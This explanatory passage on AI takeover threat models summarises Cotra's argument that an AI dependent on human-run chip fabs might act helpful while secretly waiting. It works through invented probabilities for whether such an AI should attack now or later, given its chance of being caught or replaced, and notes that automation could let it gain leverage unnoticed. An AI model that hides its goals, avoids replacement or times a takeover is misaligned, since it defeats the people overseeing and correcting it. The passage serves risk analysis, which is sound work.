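An AI that needed human-run fabs would have good reason to keep people alive, healthy and willing to work, even if its goals conflicted with theirs. It might help engineers solve yield problems and design better robots. An AI with good goals would do much the same, so years of helpful behaviour would be only weak evidence of what an AI would do once it no longer needed people.

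Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because people might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Suppose an attempt to take over has a 10% chance of success now and an 80% chance in eight years, when robots can run the fabs. If the AI has a 15% chance of being caught or replaced each year, it has a 27% chance of lasting eight years. Waiting then gives it a 22% chance of success, which is better than the 10% it has now. If the annual risk is 25%, waiting gives it only an 8% chance, so acting now is better. With these invented numbers, the two choices are equally good at an annual risk of about 23%.

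Dependence on fabs doesn't guarantee that a dangerous AI would wait until it is self-sufficient before acting against people. Frequently checking and replacing AIs makes a dangerous one less likely to survive that long, but could also push it to act early out of desperation. An early attempt would at least be less likely to succeed, and people would still control the fabs if it failed.

If an AI does wait, people gain time to examine it and improve their safeguards. They also keep some power over it for as long as it needs them. But chipmakers have commercial reasons to automate the jobs that give people this power, and Cotra expects them to do so as fast as they can. She warns that once an AI population needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. An AI that wanted to reach that point might not have to do anything suspicious, because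 its owners would already be using it to help automate these jobs.
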